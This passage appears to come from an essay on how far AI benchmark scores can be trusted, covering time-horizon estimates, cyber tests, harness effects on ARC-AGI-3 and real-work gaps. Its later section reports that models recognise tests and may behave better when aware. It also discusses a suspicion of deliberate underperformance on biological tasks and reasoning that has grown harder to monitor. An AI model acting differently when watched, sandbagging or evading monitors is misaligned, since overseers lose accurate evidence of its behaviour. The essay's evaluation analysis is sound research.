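METR publishes its data and analysis code, so other people can test its claims. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 models with a more flexible curve. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models, so raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Fithian recommends reading each horizon together with plots that show how well the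 time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's own correction lowered them. A user can therefore trust the trend more than any one model's figure.

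A limit of this sort applies only while the test it describes is in use. In November, METR published results from a new set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the new set includes much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

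### Which way a test can be wrong

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. It contains most of the entries that a road authority would want from a developer.

| Entry | AISI's comparison |
|---|---|
| Finding | Leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier |
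| Cases | 70 short hacking tasks, and a smaller number of simulated company networks |
| Setup | Five attempts at each short task, with a cap on the amount of text the model could process |
| Never tested | Any capability other than cyber; networks with active defenders |
| Direction of error | Probably a slight underestimate of the open-weight models, because AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of them |
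| Next test | Kimi K3, once its developer has released the parameters |

The road record has no entry on direction because errors in both directions matter equally there. They don't matter equally for dangerous capabilities, because someone preparing for an attack needs to know the most a model can do, and a test can only show that the model can do at least what it did in the test.

Later in the year, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated network and again warned that the results were a minimum and that the models could probably do more. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke in on all 12 attempts, although AISI had expected the network to withstand every model released in 2026. Twelve successes in 12 attempts make a true success rate above 78% very likely, by the same calculation as for the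 12 holidays without a serious failure.

A score can also depend on the harness, the software that passes the model each input and controls what information the model keeps. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model writes down. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

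The harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning turned off, the model scored 96.7% in the second harness, well above its best result in the standard harness. An older model was sensitive to the same features. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect on GPT-5.6 Sol.

ARC Prize argues that the harnesses measure different things. The standard one tests every company's model under the same conditions, while the other shows how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it. Both figures are correct, and ARC Prize has promised to label each one in future. It also points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

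The labels didn't stop people from mixing the figures up. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, traces a widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%, while Astra's 99.9% came from a different one. TNW admits that its own first report left out this difference. This supports the objection that people ignore records, and here no software could have enforced the limit. The best protection may be to print the condition on the same line as the score, so that anyone who copies the line has to delete the condition to get the score alone.

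### When being tested is a regime

If a model's success rate is consistent across tests but consistently different in ordinary use, then the tests all come from one regime, however many there are.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. Test designers need clear instructions and answers that a program can check, but real work often has neither. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's index of test results.

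In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam tries to measure the gap between estimates based on test scores and results inside companies. Company data suggest that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools. The estimates based on test scores are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

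That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of testing. METR's human times come from skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If so, a factor of about three or four remains. The test-based estimates are also extrapolated from Epoch's index, not measured directly on the models in question. Even so, someone who expected a long horizon to hold for their own work would be badly disappointed.

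Models can also respond to the test itself. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models sometimes recognise when someone is testing them. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Apollo found signs of this in 41.1% of samples from a later model, GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort. OpenAI acknowledges in its safety document for that model that this awareness limits what its behavioural tests can show. Its document for the next release, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor.

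If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test underestimates how often it will misbehave in use. Let a be the share of test cases that the model recognises. Then

rate in tests = a × rate when aware + (1 − a) × rate when unaware

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it is aware of being tested and misbehaves in 2% of other cases. If it is aware in 41.1% of tests, the measured rate is 1.2%. If it is aware in all of them, the measured rate falls to zero, but the rate in ordinary use is still 2%. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the zero look more certain.

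Scoring only the cases with no sign of awareness may not avoid this, because a model may recognise a test without showing it, and the cases it fails to recognise may differ in other ways, such as being easier. An evaluator who finds the clue that gives the test away can remove it, but to someone who doesn't know the clue, the change between testing and use is a relation shift, since similar requests lead to different behaviour.

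Suspicion of test awareness can be taken too far. Thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra sensed it was being tested and was less inclined, consciously or not, to do well on some biological tasks. One reason for the suspicion is that an outside group found large improvements where OpenAI's tests found very little progress. That is possible, but the groups used different tests, which could produce the same disagreement even if the model had noticed nothing. Awareness also matters less for some results than for others. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, whether or not it knew the network was simulated.

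Tests that resemble ordinary work leave fewer clues. Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in which GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. These tasks are closer to real use than puzzles are, but they come from one company's programmers, and other customers will make different kinds of requests.

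OpenAI also monitors the model when customers use it with tools, which provides evidence from the conditions that matter to those customers. The evidence is incomplete because OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast reports that the model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor, but that monitoring based only on its actions had become more effective.

A user can avoid much of the difficulty by asking only how well the model does the job they need. Suppose a transport authority wants a general-purpose model to sort residents' complaints by subject. It can take 500 complaints that staff have already sorted, run them through the software it plans to use, and count the mistakes separately for typed letters, scanned handwriting and each language. The range of inputs is now known, and real letters contain little that would let the model detect a test. If the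 model gets 3% of typed letters wrong and 30% of handwritten ones, the authority can send the handwritten ones to a person. It should repeat the count whenever the supplier changes the model, so the review date in this record is the date of the next release.
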